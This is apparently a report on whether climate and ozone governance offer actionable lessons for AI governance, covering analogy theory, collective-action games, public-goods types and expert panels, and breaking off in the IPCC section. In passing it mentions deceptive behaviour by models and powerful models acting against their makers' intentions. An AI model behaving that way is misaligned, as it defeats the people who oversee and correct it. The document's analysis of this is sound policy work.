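# Does climate governance offer AI governance usable lessons or only a diagnosis?

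## Climate governance, AI governance and the dispute over what carries across

Climate governance is the set of treaties, national laws and scientific bodies through which governments try to limit global warming and the damage it does. AI governance is a younger and looser set of laws, company policies and international meetings that aim to limit the harm from artificial intelligence. In both fields the danger crosses borders and comes from profitable activity, so people who work on AI policy often look to climate policy for guidance. People disagree about whether it offers that guidance or only shows how badly things can go.

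Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, wrote an essay arguing that AI governance ignores the lessons of three decades of climate policy about systemic risk (harm that spreads from one connected system to the next), lock-in (early choices that become too hard to undo) and precaution (acting before the harm is certain). In a longer draft, she put the window for precaution at decades for climate and perhaps only years for AI. A reader who works on climate called the essay fascinating and many of its parallels true, but asked what AI people should learn from it that would make them act better than climate people had. The parallels felt to this reader like "negative updates", or reasons to think worse of the world's chances of acting wisely on a fast-moving, politicised problem.

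Schwab agreed that the essay was "more diagnostic", partly because it addressed both climate and AI readers, and the lessons for each differ. Schwab then offered AI people three lessons, which this report tests below. Lawmakers could turn specific benchmarks of dangerous ability into legal requirements that a model must meet before release, building on the tests that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, already runs. Treaty drafters could penalize opting out through market access or liability. Campaigners could advance their proposals through the political channels that climate groups and others have spent decades opening.

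Two of these three draw on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. According to Schwab, Montreal had the measurable indicators and the trade measures against countries that did not sign, while the Paris Agreement on climate failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty. So the advice about what to copy comes mostly from ozone policy, while climate policy contributes a warning and some well-connected campaigners.

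### Actionable and diagnostic lessons

An actionable lesson is a conclusion from one field that specifies something a named actor in another should do and would not otherwise have done. A diagnostic lesson describes a problem, or how hard it is to solve, without itself naming a remedy. Suppose a woman about to open a café hears that the bakery next door lost a week's stock because a power cut silenced its freezer alarm. That lesson is actionable, and she buys an alarm with a battery. If she hears instead that half the cafés on the street closed within three years, the lesson is diagnostic, because she has learned something important but not what to change about her own café.

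Diagnostic lessons can still be useful. The café owner may respond to one by keeping more cash in reserve or not opening at all. A funder who concludes from climate history that treaties take decades may decide to spend the money elsewhere, but cannot learn from that history where to spend it. In such an analogy, the source case is the known case it starts from, here climate or ozone policy, and the target case is AI.

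### The climate and ozone regimes

Governments held their first large conference on the environment in Stockholm in 1972. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate science for governments. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, countries opened the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change for signature. The convention set a common aim and created a regular meeting of its members, the Conference of the Parties (COP), to work out the commitments.

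The first COP met in Berlin in 1995 and led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required industrialised countries to reduce their emissions but placed no such duty on developing countries, including China. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions kept rising. Negotiators sought a broader deal in Copenhagen in 2009 but produced only a non-binding declaration. The Paris Agreement of 2015 then settled for pledge and review, in which each party sets its own commitment and the others examine its progress, with no penalties for missing it. In 2024 the world had its first full calendar year above 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the agreement's two limits. One hot year does not by itself breach that limit, which refers to long-term averages.

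*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) notes that governments meeting in Berlin agreed to seek binding commitments in 1995, while by Perlo's account very strong scientific consensus on human responsibility for warming arrived only by 2001. Disagreement among experts did not stop governments from negotiating, though Perlo thinks the negotiations mostly did not achieve much.

The ozone treaties form a separate regime from the climate treaties, with their own members' meetings, fund and scientific panels. The 1985 Vienna Convention set the framework, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. The two regimes overlap on hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and which the parties to Montreal agreed in 2016 to phase down. Writers on AI often treat the two regimes as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum*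 (2025), for instance, discusses Montreal among the lessons of climate change, and attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable substitutes and financial help for developing countries. Those may well be the right reasons, but counting Montreal as climate governance makes the climate record look better than it is.

### Who governs AI at the end of 2026

No single treaty or agency governs AI. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The European Union has a comprehensive AI Act, China has rules on generative AI and on labelling what it produces, and the US Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Council of Europe has opened a binding convention on AI and human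 rights for signature. International summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 have produced voluntary statements.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, as Perlo records. The UN General Assembly has created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. United Nations University's *Aligning AI and Climate Governance* identified these two bodies in 2024 as the main AI proposals in the draft Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital policy. Both are now at work. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticizes the panel's report for treating AI models as if nobody had made them. Climate policy has had roughly the same arrangement since the 1990s, with an expert panel and a recurring meeting of governments.

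### Collective action, free riding and deep uncertainty

In a collective action problem, each party gains by not contributing, although all would gain if everyone did. Suppose a country bears 2% of the world's climate damage, and an emissions cut would cost it $100 million and prevent $1 billion of damage worldwide (the numbers are invented). The country itself would get back only $20 million, so on a narrow view of its interests it does better to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

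*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) puts the same structure in a small table. Each cell gives the outcome's rank for your country and then for the others, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Others cut emissions | Others pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country cuts emissions** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Your country pollutes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the others cut emissions, you get a payoff of 4 by polluting and 3 by cutting. If they pollute, you get 2 by polluting and 1 by cutting. Polluting is better for you either way, and the same is true for the others, so everyone pollutes and gets 2, when they could all have cut and gotten 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

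AI developers face a similar problem. A company that holds a model back for more testing loses customers, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the added safety. Governments face it too, since strict rules may drive the industry abroad. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* calls the climate crisis the epitome of the world's failure to solve such problems, and argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using that leverage.

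AI may be easier to govern than climate. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of a career on climate, points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. A bargain among so few is at least imaginable. But the same essay adds that restraint is harder to argue for in AI, because people have been promised that AI will cure cancer, and nobody promised that of fossil fuels.

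Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on the model that should produce them. A roulette player faces risk but not deep uncertainty, because the odds are known. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge book on world politics, calls a setting like roulette a "small world" and a deeply uncertain one a "large" world, and places both climate and AI in the large world.

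Uncertainty seems to differ between the two fields. Climate scientists agree on the physics of warming but argue over its speed and extent, and the chapter quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel calling people the greatest uncertainty of all. AI researchers have no comparable agreed theory to start from. Yoshua Bengio thinks AI could threaten human existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, considers that idea nonsense.

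Uncertainty of this kind does not justify waiting. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* uses the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely catastrophe, if it is bad enough, justifies strong climate policy now. The argument applies fairly easily to AI, but it does not establish which policy to adopt, so on its own it is only a diagnosis.

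### Models, warnings and false friends

Climate governance is only one of the precedents proposed for AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that borrow from the IPCC, civil aviation, financial standard-setting and arms control. RAND, an American research organisation, chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as its four historical cases to compare with AI, and left out climate.

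Writers who see a usable model in climate policy most often point to the IPCC. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) calls it "a blueprint" for assessing AI risks under uncertainty. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference take up consensus-building, and offers lessons from the IPCC's history on how to do it. Jessica Melugin, in an opinion piece on KPNW, rejects the IPCC as a model. She argues that political representatives shape its reports, that its summaries lean towards alarm, and that markets handle a fast-changing technology better than expert panels do.

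Others want AI governance to copy the politics of climate action. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written in the months after ChatGPT's release, recommends building organisations and relationships with politicians now, so that they are ready when technical solutions arrive. It credits decades of such work for the large climate subsidies in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* reaches a compatible diagnosis, that both fields lack political will more than they lack technical fixes. Resources has the most concrete advice of the group, including a permanent public fund to share AI profits, like those Norway and Alaska built from oil money, and local benefits for towns that host data centres. These proposals are specific enough to follow, though they come from energy policy more than from climate treaties.

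In *AI is moving fast*, published in The Conversation, Milica Stilinovic, Francesco Bailo and Jonathon Hutchinson admire climate governance as a flexible framework that has kept the world's attention on a changing risk, while granting that it has yet to show it can meaningfully reduce emissions. They conclude that people need to think about AI risks on a global scale and accept that experimentation will persist. This advice sounds practical and is hard to disagree with, but it is hard to say who would act differently because of it.

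A second group treats the climate record chiefly as a list of mistakes. Perlo reads the COP meetings as two decades of delay and urges leaders to open talks on binding AI agreements at the next summit, with draft text ready in case severe risks materialise. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, observes that voluntary climate commitments have often achieved little and suggests that voluntary AI commitments may also prove inadequate. *Notes from the other existential risk* mostly criticises campaigners, who relied on frightening facts, treated adaptation as surrender and waited for a crisis to prompt action.

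A third group thinks the comparison itself misleads. *Analysis of key AI analogies* makes the milder case that AI matches no precedent closely and that anyone who relies on a single analogy will develop blind spots. *Why AGI is not like climate change* goes much further. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, and argues that the payoffs in the climate table above change over time. As damage mounts, a stable climate becomes the best outcome for every country, so the payoffs for mutual restraint rise to 4, 4 and the lone polluter's payoff drops to 3. Each country then wants to cut emissions as long as it trusts the others to cut theirs. With AGI, the essay argues, the payoffs stay the same because a lead does not lose its value with use, the race may have only one round, and rivals cannot easily monitor each other.

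The half of this argument that concerns climate looks too optimistic. In the earlier example of a country that bears 2% of the damage, doubling the harm from its emissions raises its own return on the cut from $20 million to $40 million, still far short of the $100 million cost. Mounting damage alone does not end free riding until the damage is enormous. Cheaper technology has arguably done more to change this calculation. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* puts the price of solar panels in 1975 at about 400 times the price in 2023. Yet that essay, which favours the comparison between climate and AI, doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on cost as solar power came to beat coal.

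So an admirer and a critic of the comparison agree that nothing on the AI side will by itself make restraint advantageous. But the critic argues that a competitor who loses control of its system wins nothing, so racing would lose its appeal if competitors came to believe this was the likely result. *Why AGI is not like climate change* therefore recommends shared evidence of alignment failures (cases in which powerful models act against their makers' intentions) and monitoring of compute (the computing power used to train and run models). It suggests the verification of nuclear tests as a precedent for the monitoring.

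## How to test an analogy between climate and AI

The many resemblances between climate change and AI prove very little by themselves. A woman opening a café might expect to thrive because a thriving bakery has the same landlord, opening hours and blue awning. Those likenesses won't help her if the bakery lives off commuters from the bus stop outside its door and her café is around the corner. She has to know why the bakery does well before she can learn from it.

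### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The philosopher Mary Hesse worked out this requirement in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She pictured an analogy as two columns, one for each case. If the cases are sound and light, the rows pair echoes with reflections, loudness with brightness, and pitch with colour. The features within each column are also connected. Sound echoes, for instance, because it travels in waves. Hesse held that similarities between the columns support a prediction only if the connections within them are causal and the case being predicted lacks nothing essential to those connections.

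Even then the prediction can fail. Nineteenth-century physicists correctly believed that light travels as waves. Because sound waves need a medium such as air, they supposed that light needed one too, which they called the ether, but it doesn't exist. The analogy gave them a good reason to look for the ether, and an analogy can't give much more than that.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, made the standard more explicit in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Someone who argues from analogy has to state how the shared features led to the result in the source case. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference that would break it. Differences that do not affect the connection do not count against the argument.

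Under Bartha's rule, some quick objections to climate analogies fail. Carbon dioxide is a gas and an AI model is software, but this matters only if the climate arrangement being compared relied on some property of the gas. Sometimes it did, since a government can estimate a country's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, but nobody can work out how dangerous a model is from the electricity used to train it.

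In a 1983 paper on what she called structure-mapping, the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that a good analogy matches a connected set of relations and ignores surface features. Her best-known example compares the atom to the solar system. The sun attracts the planets and is far heavier than they are, and together these facts explain why the planets go around it. People who understand the comparison carry these relations over to the nucleus and electrons, but they don't expect the nucleus to be hot and yellow like the sun.

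People are much better at recognising such matches than at thinking of them. Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus (1993) had volunteers read stories, including one about a hawk who gives a hunter feathers for his arrows in return for his promise not to shoot her. Some days later the volunteers read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Stories with similar characters reminded them of the originals far more often than stories with the same plot but different characters, such as one in which a small country sells computers to a hostile neighbour in return for peace. Yet when the researchers asked which pairs matched well enough to support an inference, the volunteers favoured those with the same plot.

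AI may remind people of climate because both have worried scientists, international summits and graphs that curve upwards. The comparison could still be right, but the fact that it comes to mind easily is not evidence for it.

### How governments use past cases

In early 1976 a young soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and American health officials were reminded of the 1918 flu pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the campaign that December, after some of the more than 40 million people it had vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

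Richard Neustadt and Ernest May discuss this episode in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how officials use history. They advise officials to separate what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then to list the similarities and differences between then and now. One difference was that doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims in 1918. The lists take little effort to make and would catch many errors. But they don't show which differences matter, so officials still need something like Hesse's causal requirement to decide that.

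In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War. He found that analogies helped officials define the situation, judge the stakes and find a course of action, and then assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. Comparison with the Korean War made intervention look both necessary and winnable, but China's entry into that war was a reason to keep the escalation limited and gradual. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued unsuccessfully that the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu was a better guide.

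Khong calls all six jobs "diagnostic tasks", including recommending a policy, so "diagnostic" has a broader meaning in Khong's book than in the phrase "diagnostic lesson" here. Khong's account still explains why a diagnostic lesson can have consequences. An official influenced by the climate record may give an AI treaty a lower chance of success without citing climate as a reason.

The political scientist Richard Rose was more interested in programmes that governments could borrow. *Lesson-Drawing in Public Policy* (1993) treats a lesson as a programme for action that draws on experience elsewhere. To draw one, an official has to work out how the foreign programme operates, including the laws, money and staff it relies on, then design a version for home and estimate in advance whether it would work there. The official may copy the programme, adapt it or combine parts of several.

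### The six-question test

The test for the cases that follow combines these ideas. The combination is this report's own, and none of the scholars above proposed it.

1. What did the arrangement do?
2. Did it work for the reason that the analogy relies on?
3. What conditions did it need?
4. Does AI meet those conditions?
5. Do other precedents already give the same advice?
6. Who would act differently?

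Rose calls for a description of how the climate arrangement works and the conditions it needed, and Hesse and Bartha call for a causal reason. One can then check AI against those conditions using Neustadt and May's lists, comparing only the relations that Gentner would carry over. Because Rose includes a programme for action, one can also ask who would act differently, which separates an actionable lesson from a diagnostic one.

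None of these writers raises the question about other precedents, but it belongs in the test because an analogy can be sound and still add nothing. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, points out that policymakers have acted on risks they could not quantify in pandemics, genetic modification and climate change. A regulator could therefore have learned from fields other than climate policy that it is sometimes right to act before anyone can calculate the odds. The climate precedent can make that advice more credible, but climate governance should not be credited with discovering it.

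Some popular analogies are of limited use. *AI is moving fast*, for example, praises climate governance as a flexible framework. If the framework was meant to reduce emissions, it has no proven success to copy. The analogy may hold if the purpose was to keep the world's attention on the problem, but then it only supports the claim that AI governance can hold attention too.

A more modest proposal holds up better. Resources suggests that AI companies building data centres hire locally, avoid large tax breaks and support local institutions. It notes that coal, oil and gas projects usually have strong local support because they bring jobs, royalties and tax revenue, and that wind and solar developers have begun to offer comparable benefits. One large solar project in Indiana, which met heavy opposition at first, now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and land leases, buys steel locally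 and lets animals graze beside the panels. Data centres face similar resistance, and the article cites an estimate that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of possible investment in them across the United States.

The arrangement is clear enough, and it is plausible that the payments changed people's minds, though the Indiana example alone does not show this. The arrangement needs a developer with money to share and neighbours with the power to obstruct. Data centres meet both conditions, although they employ few people once construction ends. One could draw the same lesson from almost any mine, factory or wind farm. It is still actionable, because a data-centre company that followed it would act differently if it had planned to demand a tax break. But the lesson is about building things near people, and has no bearing on whether the models inside the data centre are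 dangerous.

### Published comparisons of climate and AI risk

In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published early results from a project that scored historical analogies for AI. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* listed six ways in which a historical case might resemble the invention of AGI and rated several cases on them. MIRI concluded that climate policy probably offers limited insight, because the expected damage from climate change looked very small compared with that from AI.

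This large difference matters under Bartha's rule only if the size of a danger moves governments to act, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), summarises a 2022 chapter by the institute's Seth Baum and colleagues that compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. One of the chapter's main conclusions is that even the extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to get people to reduce it. If so, the gap in expected damage is a weaker guide to how governments will behave than MIRI supposed.

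Baum and colleagues chose each risk because it resembles AI in a particular way. Biotechnology, like AI, is risky but has many benefits, and its scientists have publicly debated their own research since the 1975 Asilomar conference. Nuclear weapons show what a race for a strategic technology can look like. Global warming, like AI risk, comes partly from powerful companies pursuing profit, and the fossil fuel industry played down the danger. The idea that an asteroid could destroy civilisation once had what GCRI calls a high "giggle factor", but policymakers learned to take it seriously.

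This selection avoids relying on a single case and keeps separate the features that make each comparison useful. The general lessons are less specific. People's incentives and cultural outlook affect how they see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain, and wider political conditions affect what anyone can do about it. Both claims are diagnoses, but the chapter comes closer to advice when it concludes that success often depends on support from those who stand to lose. A campaigner could act on that by designing a proposal some AI companies would accept, but the advice would be the same without the climate case.

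#### Ojanen's eight attributes

Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, examined climate and AI alone and in more detail. Ojanen compared the two on eight attributes that affect their governance:

- how certain the science is
- how the harm is spread over space
- how it is spread over time
- whether it grows in proportion to its cause
- how far early choices constrain later ones
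- who is accountable
- what capacity there is to deal with the problem
- what dealing with it costs

Ojanen concluded that climate change may be the harder long-term problem because it creates a clearer conflict between generations. People who cut emissions today make sacrifices that mostly benefit people not yet born. With AI, many of those who would make sacrifices for the sake of caution would also live to benefit from it. Ojanen also found the extreme cases similar, since a climate tipping point and a misaligned advanced AI could each have irreversible results, and recommended precaution for both.

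*Governing the unprecedented*, the longer draft of Josephine Schwab's essay, seems to object to Ojanen's framework. It criticises "one recent study", unnamed but with ratings that fit the framework, for treating AI's effects as intermittent, confined to particular sectors and low to medium in economic stakes. Schwab thinks such ratings understate how fast AI risk moves. AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological design, drone swarms in combat and deceptive behaviour by models are already among the short-term harms, Schwab argues, and AI may compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training.

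Schwab is right about the pace. In 2026, Resources likewise put the worst climate risks decades or centuries away and the catastrophes that some AI experts fear within the next several years. It cited as a warning the potential of Anthropic's Mythos model to disrupt power grids and banks. Ratings of "intermittent" and "low to medium" look badly out of date.

But faster AI does not overturn Ojanen's main argument, and in one respect strengthens it, because the sooner harm arrives, the more the people who pay for prevention are the same people who benefit. However, speed also leaves governments less time to agree, pass laws and find out whether the laws work. The motive to act therefore seems stronger for AI than for climate change, but the time to act seems shorter. I see no good way to combine these differences into one score, and a score would not tell a government what to do.

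#### Wiener and Rowell on adaptive regulation

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has direct experience of climate governance, which most people in this debate lack. According to his CV (2026), he helped negotiate the 1992 climate convention and was later a lead author of an IPCC chapter on international cooperation. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, Wiener and Rowell (2025) look to climate policy for lessons on AGI.

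A related paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), identifies four features that make a new technology hard to regulate. Regulators know little about it at first, it keeps changing, it may bring extreme harms or benefits, and people may react to the rules in ways that defeat them. The paper recommends adaptive regulation for the first two, with regulators scheduling reviews in advance and revising the rules as they learn. It also recommends that regulators specify the extreme outcomes they fear and use scenarios to plan for them before there is any sign of them.

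*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* draws most directly on climate policy in its treatment of reactions. Climate policymakers distinguish mitigation, which limits warming, from adaptation, which helps people live with the warming that happens anyway. The paper recommends both wherever a technology or its operators may evade a rule or provoke a backlash against it. For AI, a government would restrict dangerous models and also prepare its hospitals, banks and power grids in case someone gets around the restriction. The parallel is imperfect because carbon dioxide cannot act to evade a rule, as an AI system or its operators might, but that difference makes preparation more important for AI.

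A regulator that had planned only to restrict models could act on this lesson. It may not have needed climate policy to think of it, since people who work on computer security also try to keep attackers out while preparing for break-ins. Scheduled review works when a mistake shows up and someone can correct it, but it offers little protection against a mistake that nobody can undo, so the paper sensibly treats extreme outcomes separately.

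### Emissions cuts and geoengineering as source cases

All these comparisons treat climate change as one case. But the choice of source case affects which policies look natural, often before anyone has argued for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 experiment on metaphors for crime. People who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures similar to those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law and order, so the metaphor shifted opinion without determining it. The review argues that institutional models work similarly. Proposing an IPCC for AI, or an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), suggests which of AI's problems need global governance and whether a new organisation could handle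 them.

Climate policy contains at least two very different problems. Warming will stop for good only if nearly every large economy cuts its emissions, and each is tempted to leave the work to others. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. It poses almost the opposite problem, because one country might be able to do it alone, even if most of the world objected. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* stresses that experiments on this scale could affect the whole climate system in ways nobody can know in advance.

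"The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering" (2008), by the economist Scott Barrett, pointed out the reversal, arguing that geoengineering looks cheap enough for a single country to have reason to use it. Martin Weitzman later called this the free-driver problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem, in which countries do too little because others will pay. The country that wants the most cooling can act alone and do too much, so it may end up setting the temperature for everyone.

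Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) offers a broader scheme that sorts global public goods by whose effort decides the outcome. A global public good is a benefit that reaches people everywhere, whether or not they helped to provide it. The AI counterparts in this table are not Barrett's.

| Type of good | What decides the outcome | Barrett's example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
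| Single best effort | The most effective single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a safety method and publishing it |
| Weakest link | The party that does least | Eradicating a disease | Keeping equally dangerous models from thieves |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | Cutting emissions | Repairing the world's vulnerable software |
| Mutual restraint | Whether every party holds back | Not using nuclear weapons | Not building models above an agreed level of danger |
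| Coordination | Whether parties make the same choice | A standard measure of time | Using common methods to test models |

AI safety thus includes several types of goods, some much easier to provide than others. A laboratory that discovers a better way to detect deception in models can help everyone by publishing it, without a treaty. Common testing methods need an agreement, but once they exist, most companies have little reason to depart from them. The worst fears about frontier AI concern mutual restraint, which a single party can spoil for everyone.

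A tonne of avoided emissions has the same effect on the climate whichever country avoids it, but the total risk from AI can depend mostly on the least careful company. Suppose five companies build powerful models (the numbers are invented). Four each run a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the fifth runs a 10% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe that year is 1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.9), or about 10.4%. Eliminating the risk from all four careful companies would only lower the total to 10%, while cutting the fifth company's risk to 0.1% would lower it to about 0.5%.

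Under these conditions, a rule that binds the most reckless developer achieves much more than one that slightly raises the requirements for everyone. Such a rule is easier to apply because there are few leading developers, so governments can at least identify them, but the large private gains from AI make it harder. A country that cools the planet shares the benefit with every other country, while a company that builds a more capable model gets revenue, and its government may get a military advantage. Rapid change also makes restraint harder, since a system that only five companies can build this year may be within reach of fifty in a few years.

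Building frontier AI is more like geoengineering than like cutting emissions, though whoever goes first stands to gain much more. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* compares the two: geoengineering could let individual countries alter the global climate, and AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Schwab, in *Governing the unprecedented*, also compares them and warns that solar geoengineering companies are already attracting investment without adequate rules. *Why AGI is not like climate change* rejects the climate comparison partly because AGI offers such a large reward for defecting. That is a good objection to comparing AI with cutting emissions, but it is weaker against the comparison with geoengineering.

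Scholars disagree about who the free drivers would be. Edward Parson, a law professor at UCLA, argues that people have overstated the risk of geoengineering by small states or private groups, and that powerful states are a more serious concern. To keep the planet cool, a country would have to continue geoengineering for years in full view of stronger neighbours who could stop it. Frontier AI also requires great resources today, which suggests that its free drivers would be powerful states and rich companies too. But someone who steals or copies a trained model needs far fewer resources than the company that built it, and nobody can copy a fleet of aircraft that way. In *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, Möller and Young want researchers to study the technology as an instrument of power as well as a response to warming. Most people already accept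 that states see AI as an instrument of power.

Solar geoengineering is the better match for AI, but it offers less as a model. Governments have no treaty devoted to it and no long record of restraining anyone determined to try it. The comparison therefore fails the part of the test about whether the arrangement worked, because there is hardly an arrangement to examine. It still helps to show that the problem for AI governance is how to stop an eager country, rather than how to make reluctant countries contribute, as it is with emissions.

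### What an imperfect analogy can still provide

Sophia Hatz would probably say this is already a respectable result. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, she reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or the Cold War. Critics often dismiss these comparisons because AI is a general-purpose technology, consists of software and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that the critics assume an analogy's only use is to transfer a policy. She found three other uses that do not need close similarity.

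Analogies can supply concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Analogies can also supply warnings. Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals close behind would leave them almost no time for it. Finally, analogies can widen the range of options people will discuss. In the 1940s serious people proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activities, which makes it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

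Hatz is right that these uses have value, and climate policy can serve them too. The free driver is a useful concept for AI even if no one ever governs geoengineering well. Ord's warning is even actionable, since it gives developers a reason to start safety research earlier than they otherwise might. The six-question test would be too strict if it excluded everything except policies to copy.

Even a warning drawn from a past failure depends on why the failure happened. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but it failed. According to Hatz's summary, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan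 Dafoe blame a wider set of causes, including the growing hostility of the Cold War, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, a fairer offer might have succeeded. But if the Cold War alone would have made any plan fail, AI negotiators should worry more about timing than about the terms they offer.

The wider range of options needs similar care, because a proposal can become respectable without becoming any more likely to work. Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, but that is not evidence that a modern equivalent would succeed. Hatz acknowledges that researchers cannot rerun history with one thing changed, and that they often have only a single case to learn from. Climate policy has the same weakness, since the world has had one Kyoto Protocol and one Paris Agreement, and nobody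 knows how emissions would have developed without them.

### When a diagnosis changes a decision

One reader took "negative updates" from *What AI governance can learn from climate*. Whether these updates have any practical use depends on what the reader was planning to do before reading it.

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects that cost the same. A campaign for an international AI treaty would be worth 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Work on national safety measures would be worth 25 for certain. The foundation first gives the treaty a 40% chance, so the campaign is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, and the foundation funds it. Then its staff study three decades of climate negotiations and lower the chance to 10%. The campaign is now worth only 10 on average, so the foundation should switch to national measures, even though the study gave it no clauses to use in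 a treaty or a law.

Suppose instead that the foundation had first put the chance at 20%. The campaign would have been worth 20, so the foundation would already have chosen national measures. If its staff then lowered the chance to 10%, it would have learned something true and discouraging, but its choice would not change.

The break-even chance is the sure payoff divided by the payoff from success, here 25/100, or 25%. A diagnosis changes the choice only if it moves the estimate across 25%. Neustadt and May recommend a question they credit to Russell Alexander, a public-health professor who advised on the swine flu campaign. He asked what new information would make the advisers change their minds. For the foundation, the answer is anything that convinces it the treaty's chance is on the other side of 25%.

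The same reasoning gives the value of studying the analogy. Suppose the foundation, still at 40%, expects a good history of climate negotiations to move its estimate to either 10% or 70%, with equal likelihood. Without the history, it backs the treaty and expects 40. With the history, it will choose national measures and get 25 half the time, and otherwise back the treaty and expect 70, for an average of 47.5. The history is worth up to the difference, 7.5. If the foundation instead starts at 15% and expects to end at 10% or 20%, it will choose national measures either way, so the history is worth nothing for this decision.

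The example leaves out that climate history is discouraging about national politics as well as treaties. Resources observes that American researchers have worked out many good energy and climate policies, including carbon prices, that the federal government has never adopted. If this persuades the foundation that its national measures have only a 50% chance of becoming law, they are worth 12.5 on average instead of 25, and the break-even chance for the treaty falls to 12.5%. A foundation that has lowered its estimate for the treaty from 40% to 20% should now stay with the treaty, because 20% is still above break-even. General pessimism about politics is therefore no reason to switch, and the foundation needs to know whether the climate record lowers the treaty's prospects more than those of the alternatives.

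## Expert assessment: the IPCC and the scientific panels on AI

The IPCC is the part of climate governance that people most often propose to copy for AI, and two newer bodies have copied some of it. Every five to eight years, hundreds of unpaid scientists review the published research on climate change and write three long reports, covering the physical science, the impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways to cut emissions. They then condense these into a synthesis. The IPCC's members are governments, which take part at almost every stage.

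### How the IPCC produces a report

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts and officials draft an outline. Under IPCC rules (2018), member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Arguments over content begin at this stage. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, a chapter based partly on watching IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, reports that oil-producing countries sometimes oppose the words "fossil fuel" in an outline.

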